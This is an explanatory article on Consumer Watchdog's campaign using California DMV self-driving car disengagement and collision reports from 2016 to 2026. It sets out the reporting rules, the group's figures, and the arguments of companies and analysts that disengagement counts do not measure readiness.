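# Consumer Watchdog's analyses of California's self-driving car disengagement reports

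## What California's disengagement and collision reports recorded

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to file annual disengagement reports with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published them. Each report listed how far a company's cars had driven themselves and how often they had dropped out of self-driving mode, either because the technology failed or because the person behind the wheel had to take over for safety. From January 2016 to February 2019, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to argue that the cars were not ready to run without a human driver. Companies and many analysts replied that the number of human takeovers does not measure readiness. The DMV dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026.

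Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California. The consumer advocate Harvey Rosenfield founded it in 1985, according to its *About Us* page, and much of its work since then has concerned insurance rates. It has used its present name since 2008, according to its *Request for Finding of Eligibility* (2018), a filing with the state's insurance department. The group had campaigned for years against Google's handling of personal data before it took up Google's cars. John Simpson, the director of its privacy project, spoke for it about the cars, and Adam Scow did so later.

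### The 2012 statute and the rules of 2014 and 2018

Before 2012, California had no ban on self-driving cars and no specific rules for them. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) allowed companies to test them on public roads if each car had a licensed driver in the driver's seat who monitored it and could take over immediately if the technology failed or another emergency arose. The driver had to work for the company or act on its behalf, and the company had to show it could cover $5 million in damages. Cars with driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or automatic emergency braking did not count as autonomous if a human still had to control or monitor them. The Legislature left the details to the DMV, with a deadline of January 1, 2015.

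The DMV created the requirement for disengagement reports, which the statute does not mention, in its own testing rules. Those rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints them in full. They covered only testing by manufacturers, but "manufacturer" included any company that fitted the technology to someone else's car, so the rules applied to Google. A company needed a testing permit from the DMV. Each of its test drivers needed three years with a license, a nearly clean driving record and a training course that included recovering from hazardous situations. The DMV had not yet written rules for cars with nobody in the driver's seat or for cars that the public could use.

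Under rules the California DMV finished in 2018, companies could apply from April 2 of that year for permission to test without a driver and permission to deploy, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The two permits relied on a scale of automation that the DMV borrowed from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a human must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, it needs no human within set limits of place, road and weather, and at level 5 it needs no human anywhere. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the 2018 testing rules, a company could test at any of these three levels with a test driver, but only at level 4 or 5 without one. For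 driverless testing, it also had to keep a communication link to a remote operator, notify the local authorities, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car.

A deployment permit allowed a company to offer its vehicles to the public and, unlike a testing permit, to charge passengers. To get one, the company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe for public roads, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV extended disengagement reporting to driverless testing but not to deployment.

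### What counted as a disengagement

In 2014 the DMV defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is ..." or when the safe operation of the vehicle required the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control". Because a driverless car has no test driver, the 2018 rules added a third case, a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* still had this three-part wording in September 2024.

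Waymo (2016), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, described two kinds of disengagement in its filing for that year. In the first, the software detected a fault in itself or the hardware, such as a broken wire between the main system and its backup, an odd reading from the accelerometers or GPS, or an anomaly in the monitoring of steering or brakes. The car then alerted the test driver with a distinct sound and visual signal and immediately handed over control. These disengagements occurred 0.07 times per thousand miles. In the second, the test driver decided to take over, for example after seeing the car begin an unwanted maneuver or another road user behave recklessly. These occurred 0.13 times per thousand miles.

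The word "requires" in the second part of the definition excludes many disengagements from the reports. Test drivers take the wheel for many reasons, and the DMV said when it adopted the definition that it did not want companies to report "each common or routine disengagement". Waymo's cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many times a day, which by its own account added up to many thousands of disengagements a year in the everyday sense of the word. Its drivers took over whenever they doubted the car's safety, but also to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic. The computer also often handed over control when nothing had failed. From all these disengagements, Waymo itself selected the 124 it reported for 2016.

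### What a company filed

The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and the report was due by January 1. A company's first report instead ran from the day the DMV issued its testing permit to November 30 of the following year, so it could cover from about 11 months, for a permit issued in late December, to almost 23, for one issued in early January. Google's first report covered 14 months.

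No single batch of reports covered every company with a permit. When the reports for 2017 came out, 50 companies held testing permits but only 20 had to file, as Consumer Watchdog explained in its release. The rest had received their permits during 2017 and would report for the first time a year later. Several of the 20 had nothing to list because they had not tested on California's public roads.

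Under the 2014 rules a report had to contain, month by month:

- the number of disengagements;
- the kind of place where they happened (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility);
- the facts that caused them, including weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions, and whether the disengagement came out of a planned test;
- the miles that each car had driven in autonomous mode on public roads;
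- the time between the alert to the test driver and the moment the driver took control.

In its 2016 filing, Waymo reported 635,868 autonomous miles, most of them in and around Mountain View, and 124 disengagements, 112 of them on ordinary streets. Few of the events fit the causes the DMV had suggested. Weather accounted for one, construction zones for two and emergency vehicles for two. Waymo added its own categories, which covered nearly all the rest: 51 "software discrepancies", 30 unwanted maneuvers, 20 "perception discrepancies", 10 recklessly behaving road users and 6 wrong predictions of what other traffic would do. Each event got one line in an appendix, with the month, the type of road, the type of disengagement and a phrase for the cause. A typical entry, "Disengage for a software discrepancy", doesn't show what the car was about to do. Where the car had alerted the driver to a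 failure and Waymo could measure the delay, the driver took control after 0.90 seconds on average.

The DMV seems to have noticed the problem with the descriptions. In the 2018 rules, it asked for plain language with enough detail for a non-technical person to understand what had triggered the disengagement. Companies also had to record who or what initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), whether a driver was in the car, and whether the car was capable of running without one. They no longer had to report the reaction time. On a later version of the form (California DMV, 2020), companies listed each car on its own line, with its identification number, its disengagements for the year and its autonomous miles for each month from December to November.

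Neither version of the rules asked for a rate. Consumer Watchdog, the press and the companies worked that out themselves, by dividing the self-driving miles by the disengagements in the same period. For 2017 Consumer Watchdog took 352,544 miles and 63 disengagements from Waymo's filing:

352,544 miles ÷ 63 disengagements = 5,595.9, or about 5,596 miles per disengagement

The same rate is sometimes given as disengagements per thousand miles. Waymo (2018) put its total one mile higher, at 352,545, and reported 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles, which is 63 divided by 352.5. Waymo (2019) gave the 2017 figure as one disengagement per 5,595 miles, dropping the fraction that others rounded up. These differences are too small to matter, but larger ones are worth checking by redoing the arithmetic. For Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions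 for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) gave 1,214 miles per disengagement in 2017. Consumer Watchdog gave 1,254, which matches its figures of 131,675 miles and 105 disengagements.

### What the reports left out

The DMV intentionally left routine handovers out of the reports. Most of the other omissions were activities the testing permit didn't cover. The California DMV's release on the last full year of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), lists four: driving on private roads, testing in other states, simulation, and any system below level 3.

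California's reports had significant gaps because they did not cover simulations, testing in other states, or systems below level 3. Waymo said in 2018 that its simulators could run 2,000 driving scenarios a second at their peak. Testing in other states left no comparable public record. Consumer Watchdog named Arizona, Washington, Michigan and Pennsylvania as places where companies were testing without a similar duty to disclose, and Simpson called the California reports "only a partial picture" for that reason. Tesla reported that it had tested no autonomous vehicles on California's public roads in 2017, though its customers were already using its driver-assistance features there. Both could be true because the state's definitions did not count those features as autonomous.

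The reports also left out driving under a deployment permit. This didn't affect the reports for 2015, 2016 and 2017, because companies could not apply for such a permit until April 2018. After that, when a company did well enough to move from testing to deployment, its deployed driving no longer appeared in the disengagement reports. The gap eventually became large. All the companies testing in California together logged a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the Assembly's count, and a Waymo spokesperson, Julia Ilina, told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that most of its driving in California fell under commercial deployment.

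### Collision reports

Companies reported crashes separately from disengagements and on a much shorter deadline. Under the 2014 rules, a company had 10 days to report to the DMV any accident on a public road that arose from the operation of its autonomous vehicle and caused property damage, injury or death. The company had to identify the people involved and describe in full how the accident happened. The requirement applied to any amount of property damage, regardless of fault, if the vehicle was "in any manner involved". It also applied when the car was not driving itself, because the 2014 definition of an autonomous vehicle covered a suitably equipped car "whether or not the technology is engaged".

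Disengagement reports and collision reports overlap only partly. If another driver runs into the back of a test car waiting at a red light, the company must file a collision report but has no disengagement to count. If a test driver grabs the wheel in time to avoid a cyclist, the company counts a disengagement but files no collision report. An event belongs in both only when the car leaves self-driving mode for one of the defined reasons and there is also a crash. Adding the two sets of figures would count some events twice, and a low number in one does not guarantee a low number in the other.

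In 2018 the DMV kept the 10-day deadline but expressly limited the duty to vehicles operating under a testing permit, with or without a driver. This exempted deployed vehicles from collision reporting too, although practice was less consistent than with disengagements. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV still received crash data from companies that did not have to send it. The Frisc reviewed Waymo's reports for 2024 and 2025 and found them patchy. The company had reported a car that ran over a vacuum cleaner, but not a six-car pileup in January 2025 in which a man in another vehicle died. Ilina replied that the duty to report crashes to the DMV applied only to testing. Federal regulators had a broader reporting requirement, so a crash missing from California's files could still appear in the national database.

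## Consumer Watchdog's case for keeping a human driver

Consumer Watchdog wanted the DMV to keep a driver in every self-driving car until the maker had proved the car safe without one. It argued from the undisputed fact that a test driver takes over when the car fails, while a driverless car has no one to do so. Google was proposing a car without a steering wheel, so even an alert passenger could not have taken over. In February 2018 the DMV agreed to let remote operators monitor driverless tests, but the group didn't accept them as a substitute for a driver in the car. In Consumer Watchdog's *New CA Rules Make Dangerous Video Game Out of Robot Car Testing*, Simpson compared the arrangement to a video game "except lives will be at stake".

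The companies' own filings supplied the evidence that people had to take over. The DMV's definition left out routine takeovers, so each entry was a company's admission of a failure or a safety risk. Companies also had a commercial reason to keep the number of entries low, which further strengthens the evidence. Simpson had likened this self-reporting to Volkswagen testing its own diesel cars, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Self-driving car failures should keep human driver DMV rules says Consumer Watchdog* (2016).

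None of this proves that a car would have crashed if its driver had done nothing, as companies later emphasized. But the argument holds as long as some takeovers may have prevented crashes and the public could not tell which ones. It was reasonable to ask the company for proof because it held the data and wanted to remove the safeguard, while other people on the road would bear much of the risk. There was no federal safety standard for self-driving technology, so no other authority was going to check.

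In comments to the California DMV in April 2017, Consumer Watchdog (2017) proposed that before a company could apply to test without a driver, it should have to show that its technology worked "reasonably safely" and file a disengagement report covering at least a year of testing with a backup driver. The proposal did not specify how good the report had to be. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules had included a similar requirement, under which a company would have needed a driverless testing permit and at least one annual disengagement report before it could deploy driverless cars. Consumer Watchdog complained in March 2017 that the department had dropped the required year of testing.

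### The releases of 2016 to 2019

In December 2015 the DMV published draft regulations that required self-driving cars for public use to have a driver behind a steering wheel. Google said it was "gravely disappointed", and California's lieutenant governor, Gavin Newsom, warned that the rules might drive the industry to other states. On January 12, 2016, Consumer Watchdog used Google's own filing to defend the requirement in its first release, *Google's Own Robot Car "Disengagement" Report Shows Need For Driver Behind Wheel* (2016). Over what the group counted as 15 months, Google's technology had failed and handed control to the driver 272 times, and test drivers had felt compelled to intervene another 69 times. Simpson asked how Google could propose a car with no driver after these results.

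At a DMV workshop in Sacramento later that month, he extended the argument to all seven companies that had filed. Bosch had 625 disengagements in about 934 miles and Mercedes-Benz had 1,031 in 1,738. Tesla reported none, but did not say how far it had driven. Simpson stressed how ordinary the causes were. Google attributed 119 disengagements to "perception discrepancies", in which the sensors misread an object such as an overhanging branch, and 55 to unwanted maneuvers such as coming too close to a parked car. It attributed another 13 to weather and three to road construction. Bosch's reasons included undetected traffic lights and heavy pedestrian traffic. A car that cannot handle these conditions could get into trouble on a normal trip.

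A year later, the leading company's numbers were much better. Consumer Watchdog's *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment*, published in February 2017, put Waymo's total at 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, down from 341 over fewer miles. Simpson conceded "an improvement" but said the cars still weren't ready to drive without people. Bosch's results supported his point more clearly, with 1,442 disengagements in about 981 miles, or roughly three for every two miles. Delphi, a parts supplier, had 178 in 3,125 miles. BMW had only one and Ford only three, but each had driven less than 650 miles, too little to tell much.

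Consumer Watchdog published *Latest DMV Report Shows Robot Cars Not Safe Without Human* on February 1, 2018. Waymo had driven 5,596 miles per disengagement, which the group called "slightly better" than the year before, and Cruise had driven 1,254. Waymo's 75 cars had 63 reportable disengagements, an average of less than one per car for the year. The group also pointed to collision reports for 2017, of which Cruise had filed 22 and Waymo three. Cruise said it tested in San Francisco because the difficult streets made its cars improve faster. Simpson replied that the company was "putting more people at risk in their quest for profits". His main quotation, about "the self-serving hype of the manufacturers", was identical to the one he had given in 2017.

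Consumer Watchdog published two releases in February 2019. Adam Scow, who now spoke for the group, was somewhat more generous in the first, *State reports show that robot cars aren’t ready for public roads* (2019). He said some companies were "gradually improving", and the group called Waymo's new rate, which it put at one takeover every 16,447 miles, "significantly better" than the old one. Uber, by contrast, had reported 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles. Scow wanted much more testing before regulators even considered approving driverless cars, although Waymo had held a permit to test without a driver since October 2018.

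Consumer Watchdog took a harder line in its second release, *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*. The group added up the figures of all 28 companies that had reported testing and divided 2.04 million miles by 145,402 disengagements, nearly all of them from Uber and Apple. Scow now said the cars "aren't close to being ready for public deployment".

The table gives the main figures as the group published them, with rates worked out from its totals for the first two years.

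| Published | Company | Self-driving miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2016 | Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| January 2016 | Bosch | 934 | 625 | 1.5 |
| February 2017 | Waymo (formerly Google) | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| February 2017 | Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |
| February 2018 | Waymo | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |
| February 2018 | Cruise | 131,675 | 105 | 1,254 |
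| February 2019 | Waymo | about 1.25 million | 76 | 16,447 |
| February 2019 | Cruise | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 |
| February 2019 | All 28 companies | 2.04 million | 145,402 | 14 |

The leading company's disengagement rate improved about thirteenfold in three years by Consumer Watchdog's own figures, while the group's recommendation stayed the same. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since even the leading company's cars needed help every 16,447 miles and no outside body had certified any of the cars. But the group never said in these releases what rate would be good enough, so no company could have satisfied the group just by improving its figures.

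### The letter to the Senate

Eight days after the 2018 release, Simpson and a colleague, Sahiba Sindhu, cited the same figures in a letter asking the US Senate to halt the AV START Act, a bill that would have opened public roads to self-driving cars without requiring a human driver. A Senate committee had already approved the bill unanimously. When Consumer Watchdog published the letter, it noted that Senator Dianne Feinstein of California had placed a hold on the bill because she doubted that the technology was ready.

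Consumer Watchdog's *New Data Shows Self-Driving Cars Cannot Drive Themselves* (2018) based its argument on the best performer. It said that even in the "best-case scenario", the cars could not go more than 5,596 miles without a human taking over, and most could not go more than a few hundred. This was a good way to argue, because nobody could accuse the group of picking on the weakest company. The wording was loose, since 5,596 miles was Waymo's average, not its maximum. If anything, the letter overstated how well the other companies performed. Apart from Waymo and Cruise, ten companies tested on California's public roads in 2017, and eight of them averaged fewer than 50 miles per disengagement.

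The letter then listed the problems that had forced drivers to take control: lost GPS signals, yellow lights that were shorter than average, rapid changes in traffic, suddenly blocked lanes, badly parked cars, and hardware and software failures. Simpson and Sindhu stressed that Waymo had blamed its disengagements on its own technology and not on "extraneous conditions" such as weather or roadworks. They attributed 44 of Cruise's 105 disengagements to the car's failure to respond properly to other drivers. This mattered for their case because a company can't avoid other drivers the way it can avoid a storm, by keeping its cars off the road until it passes.

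Simpson and Sindhu wrote that the bill would let manufacturers decide for themselves whether their vehicles were ready to drive without supervision. They wanted Congress to require specific performance criteria and a certification system to verify that a car met them. Until such standards existed, they argued, any law should require a human driver behind a steering wheel. For systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which still relied on a human, they wanted safeguards to keep that person's attention on the road. The demand for certification is the stronger part of their letter. It would hold even if the disengagement rate turned out to be a poor measure of a car's readiness, because they were asking for a better test of that readiness.

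### The DMV's questions to eight companies

The causes given in the filings were often too vague to support much of an argument for or against keeping a human driver. The DMV asked Waymo, Cruise, Baidu, Delphi, Drive.ai, Nissan, Telenav and Zoox to explain what they had written in their reports for 2017, and published their answers at the end of April 2018. Waymo said a "perception discrepancy" meant that part of the car's perception system, such as a camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), had failed to detect an object correctly.

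According to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings Revealed in California DMV Reports*, Cruise described cars that planned a turn into a lane without enough room and a turn into a road with oncoming traffic approaching quickly. Baidu reported misclassified traffic lights and a late reaction to a pedestrian walking into the street. A Waymo car failed to detect that a "no right on red" signal was on, and Telenav's system mistook an overpass for a stopped car. Some entries were much milder, such as poor parking at Telenav and "jerky or uncomfortable braking" at Drive.ai. Telenav added that it expected drivers to take over occasionally because the technology was still in development.

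These descriptions supported Consumer Watchdog's case better than the totals did. A driver clearly needs to stop a planned turn into oncoming traffic, whatever the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles. The milder entries showed that a single count mixed dangerous errors with rough driving. Walford (2018), in *California DMV’s Request For Clarifications Show The Problems With Self-Driving Testing*, summarized the companies' answers and the group's reaction. Simpson accused the companies of trying "to hide behind technical jargon" and praised the DMV for pressing them. Consumer Watchdog said the answers confirmed its February analysis, but Sindhu wanted more detail, including how many perception failures came from cameras and how many from lidar.

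### What the group wanted companies to disclose

Consumer Watchdog consistently praised the DMV for publishing the reports but complained about what they left out. In January 2016 it asked Google to release any video of its disengagements and the technical data from the moments before them. At the workshop that month it also asked for disclosure of simulations and other failures of the technology. By October, Consumer Watchdog (2016) wanted quarterly disengagement reports, public video and technical data from every crash, and a police investigation of each crash. A year later Consumer Watchdog welcomed the DMV's plan for a standard form because it "should make comparisons between companies easier".

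Video would have addressed the main weakness in the group's argument, since it could show what the car was doing when the driver took over. The California DMV had proposed that companies report similar information in writing, including the type of incident each takeover had prevented, but it deleted that requirement before it adopted the 2018 rules, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). It also deleted a proposed question about whether a disengagement was related to safety or was a planned test. Readers could have used the answers to both to separate near misses from other disengagements, at least as the companies saw them.

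The group also wanted the reporting to continue after testing ended. It had asked since March 2017 for crash and disengagement reports from deployed cars. In its second release of 2019, it repeated that demand and also called for video and lidar records of crashes. It reasoned that the public would need the information most once the cars were carrying passengers without a driver.

In a July 2018 article for Automotive Testing Technology International, Simpson wrote that companies could test self-driving cars as long as a test driver could take over and the public had complete information about the program. He said regulators should ban general deployment until there were enforceable safety standards. He pointed to Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car had killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the street that March. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had registered her six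 seconds before the crash, but the car took no action.

The death in Tempe complicates the case for requiring a test driver, because the car had one. She was apparently distracted by other duties and did not intervene. According to Simpson, Uber had weakened this safeguard by recently cutting the crew from two people to one and by disabling the Volvo's standard automatic emergency braking during tests. Still, the case shows that having a driver in the seat does not guarantee safety, and that the quality of supervision matters too.

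### Robotaxis in 2023 and 2026

By August 2023, cars were already driving around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, was about to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand their robotaxi services there without limit. In an August 4 letter for Consumer Watchdog, Kloczko (2023) asked the commissioners to vote no. He cited incident and collision data but no disengagement figures. The city had reported more than 240 incidents since January in which cars had stopped abruptly, blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews, and city departments estimated that Waymo's vehicles were in injury collisions at 1.3 times the national average for human drivers.

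This evidence concerned what driverless cars had done, so it avoided the earlier dispute about what might have happened without a test driver. But blocking a street is a different kind of failure from hitting someone, and a national average that includes rural roads and highways is a rough benchmark for San Francisco. Consumer Watchdog's demand for disclosure hardly changed. Kloczko objected in *The California Public Utilities Commission Must Reject Robotaxi Expansion* that companies did not have to report the street incidents. The group wanted a reporting rule in place before any vote, but the commission approved the expansion anyway.

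Consumer Watchdog seems to have published no further analysis of disengagement reports until early 2026. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* was aimed at Nuro, which supplies the self-driving technology for a planned Uber robotaxi. Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Waymo drove 19,234 and Zoox, another robotaxi company, drove 60,682, and the group noted that both had improved. It used Waymo's rate to show how far behind Nuro was, whereas in 2018 it had used Waymo's rate to show that even the best cars failed.

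The release was part of a campaign against a California ballot measure, backed by Uber, that would limit what people injured in car crashes could recover and what their lawyers could earn. In March, Consumer Watchdog's *License to Kill* (2026) accepted that driverless cars were already on American roads and asked whether injured people would still be able to hold the companies accountable. The old concern about who takes over now applied to remote workers, some as far away as the Philippines, who advise the cars and occasionally control them. California does not require these workers to hold a driver's license. The group also called the DMV "toothless" because manufacturers did not have to prove that their cars were safe, a complaint much like the one it had made in 2017.

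Consumer Watchdog now set a very high bar for proving safety. The report quoted a RAND Corporation study, which found that companies would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Consumer Watchdog's *Uber’s New R2 Rivian Robotaxi Fleet Won’t Be Accountable To Drivers* (2026) went further and said companies would typically need to test for hundreds of millions of miles before their cars were safe to deploy. This is a different claim, because a car can be safe before anyone has enough data to prove it. At the 2025 pace of about 9 million test miles a year in California, all the companies together would need about 11 years to reach even 100 million.

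The figures on Nuro were among the last to come from disengagement reports. The California DMV was already rewriting its rules, and *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* announced a revised draft that replaced those reports with system failure reports.

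## The case against disengagements as a measure of readiness

The DMV dropped the reports after years of complaints from the companies that filed them and from several independent experts. Most of the complaints were about journalists using the figures to rank the companies, which the figures could not support. But Consumer Watchdog's main claim, that no company's cars were ready to run without a driver, did not depend on a ranking. To answer it, a critic has to show that a car with a record like Waymo's could still be safe with nobody at the wheel.

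### Takeovers that prevented no crash

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, came closest to making this argument in a January 2020 blog post. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he wrote that Cruise's test drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other drivers, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. He compared it to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel when something crazy happens on the road. A test driver has to act before anyone knows how the situation would have ended, so a careful one will often take over unnecessarily. A car that no longer needed help could therefore still have many disengagements.

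A similar problem arises when the car itself gives up control. A test car that detects a fault can hand over to its driver, but a driverless car might pull over instead. In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving cars, told Harris that he wanted to know whether Waymo's system could have dealt with any of the faults in its 2016 filing by moving to the side of the road.

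Both arguments are relevant to Consumer Watchdog's claim because they concern whether the car needed its driver. However, the legal definition already excluded courtesy takeovers, and Waymo applied a stricter filter. As Harris explained, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not acted, and reported the takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe. Vogt's objection is therefore much weaker against Waymo's figures, which Consumer Watchdog relied on most. Although Waymo calculated that only nine of its 124 disengagements in 2016 would have ended with the car hitting something, those nine are still a good reason to keep a driver.

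*Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) distinguishes "reactionary" disengagements, in which the operator dislikes what the car is doing, from more deliberate "policy" disengagements, in which the operator takes over before a situation the software has not yet learned to handle. Its author, Chris Urmson, once led Google's self-driving team and later co-founded Aurora, another developer. Aurora's operators used to take over before every unprotected left turn, where a car has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. These takeovers might not have prevented any crashes, but they still support Consumer Watchdog's case, because a car that can't make these turns isn't ready to drive alone.

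The companies could have answered many of these questions in their filings. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving vehicles, told the insurance news site Claims Journal that some of their objections were valid but others "come across as disingenuous". He thought the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement, although the rules required them to. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found good evidence for his complaint in the 2019 filings. Toyota Research Institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", while Pony.ai, a self-driving startup, gave specifics for each one. Since Pony.ai's filing shows that useful descriptions were possible, companies that used a stock phrase had little right to complain that readers lacked context.

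### Different roads and different judgments

When the DMV published the reports for 2019, its spokesman Marty Greenstein said they were "not intended to compare one company with another", because companies tested in different ways, places and conditions. Waymo said on Twitter that the disengagement metric did not give relevant insights into its system's capabilities or distinguish its performance from its competitors'.

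Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, called the reports "utterly meaningless" in 2019, according to Hawkins, in *California’s self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they’re better than nothing*, and "effectively meaningless" a year later. His reasons, which he gave to Hawkins in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, were that companies had a lot of discretion over when to disengage and did not test in uniform environments.

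Companies tested on different roads and for different purposes. In 2016 Ford tested only on Interstate 10 between Los Angeles and Arizona, while Mercedes-Benz tested on city streets. In *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018), Bosch said that its three cars in California were testing systems it had no near-term plans to sell. Its engineers concentrated on unusual situations, it said, and the goal was "not to complete an endurance run".

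Cruise's filings show how much room companies had to decide which takeovers to report. One of its cars ran a red light in San Francisco after the test driver had taken control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise did not report the takeover because, in its view, the driver had not acted out of concern for safety and the technology had not failed. Edward Niedermeyer, an auto-industry analyst, described four more cases in Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up*. In late November 2017, witnesses saw Cruise cars hesitate until their drivers took over, once behind a taco truck and once behind a bus. None of the four cases appeared in Cruise's filing. Niedermeyer asked how long a car could sit motionless on a public road before that counted as a failure.

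These differences make a ranking unreliable, but only some of them weaken Consumer Watchdog's claim. Bosch's explanation makes it a weaker example for the group, because an experimental car is little guide to the best technology available. The group's 2019 average for all companies has the same weakness, since it combined very different testing programs. But unreported takeovers like Cruise's made the cars look better than they were, which helps the group's case.

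The second part of Greenstein's warning applied more directly to Consumer Watchdog. He said the reports were not meant to support "broad conclusions on technological capabilities", and the group had drawn that kind of conclusion. But what the figures show depends on the events behind them, not on why the DMV collected them.

*Experts*, an article on Consumer Watchdog's website about the 2016 filings, included a suggestion from Steven Shladover, a transportation researcher at UC Berkeley, to follow each company over time instead of comparing companies. This would remove many of the differences in testing, because Waymo's testing in one year probably resembled its testing the year before more than it resembled Bosch's. Some differences would remain, since a company that moves to harder streets may see its rate worsen even as its cars improve. A trend also does not show how good a car must be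 to be ready.

Some of the critics wanted better evidence. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive thought policymakers should specify when a test driver should take over and require fuller descriptions of what the car did. Abuelsamid, one of the harshest critics of Consumer Watchdog's evidence, wanted every system to pass a standardized performance evaluation before its maker could test it on the street. Consumer Watchdog had asked the Senate for a similar certification in 2018.

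### Rewards for easy miles

Walker Smith called comparing companies' disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because it created perverse incentives. He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there. To look even better, he could drive many easy freeway miles in California and do his real testing elsewhere. Vogt complained of similar behavior in public demonstrations. He said companies chose routes that avoided cyclists and pedestrians and limited their cars' maneuvers.

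Urmson also told Claims Journal that if a company or the public judged the cars by their disengagement rate, test drivers would feel pressure and hesitate. He was describing a risk rather than a particular incident, but the risk is serious. A driver who waits an extra second to protect the company's figures makes the test more dangerous, including for pedestrians, who have no say in it.

Urmson (2018) had made a related argument two years earlier in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*. He wrote that too few disengagements could mean a car was not meeting enough situations its developers could learn from, while too many, especially in similar situations, suggested that the system was not learning enough. He thought companies should monitor disengagements for these signs instead of trying to minimize them just because the public would see the total.

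Aurora had an obvious interest in this view. *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020) gives the company's rate as 10.6 disengagements per thousand miles, or about one every 95 miles, barely changed from 11.5 the year before. Urmson said this was "by design", because Aurora used its time on the road to collect data in increasingly difficult places. That is a sensible way to develop a car, but his explanation also fits a car that still needs a driver.

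The incentive to report fewer disengagements is a strong argument against ranking companies by their disengagement rates, and perhaps against publishing the rates at all. But it doesn't support the claim that the cars were ready. If companies chose easy roads or their drivers held back from taking control, the reported rates were too favorable, and the cars were further from ready than Consumer Watchdog could prove.

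### Testing the reports left out

California's figures covered only a small part of the companies' work. By the end of 2018, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads across the country and more than 7 billion in simulation, according to Waymo (2019). Urmson estimated that one simulated mile could be as informative as 1,000 miles on the road, because Aurora built each test around an interaction such as merging or stopping for a pedestrian.

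The omission could make a company look worse than it was. Fenwick quoted Jack Stewart, a transportation reporter for the radio program Marketplace, who gave the example of a company that tests new, buggy software in California, near its headquarters, while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona. The objection applies to Consumer Watchdog's claim because the group used California tests to judge the technology as a whole.

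But in early 2020, the evidence from outside California's reports did not contradict Consumer Watchdog either. Waymo's ride service near Phoenix had only around 1,500 paying users, and its cars usually still carried a safety driver. Simulation results are also hard to count in a company's favor when outsiders cannot examine them. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a blog post on the filings, argues, against Aurora's position, that a company can't deploy without a fair amount of road testing, however much it simulates.

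### How companies used their own figures

The companies had a lot of money at stake. Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, put the potential American market for self-driving ride-hailing at $1 trillion, and some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion. Their financial interest is a good reason to check whether they took the same view of disengagements when the numbers were good, though it doesn't make their objections wrong.

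Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented the drop in its disengagement rate as a "marked improvement" in its technology. In February 2019, Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. It added that it needed a wider range of evidence, and that new skills and new territory would produce new disengagements. A year later, it said the metric gave no relevant insights. By then Cruise had almost caught up, with 12,221 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,219.

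Cruise changed its position even more. In February 2018 a spokesperson told Bigelow that the company was confident it could safely deploy self-driving cars in 2019 because it was improving rapidly, and cited its disengagement rate for November 2017 as an example. In January 2020, after Cruise missed that deadline, Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment.

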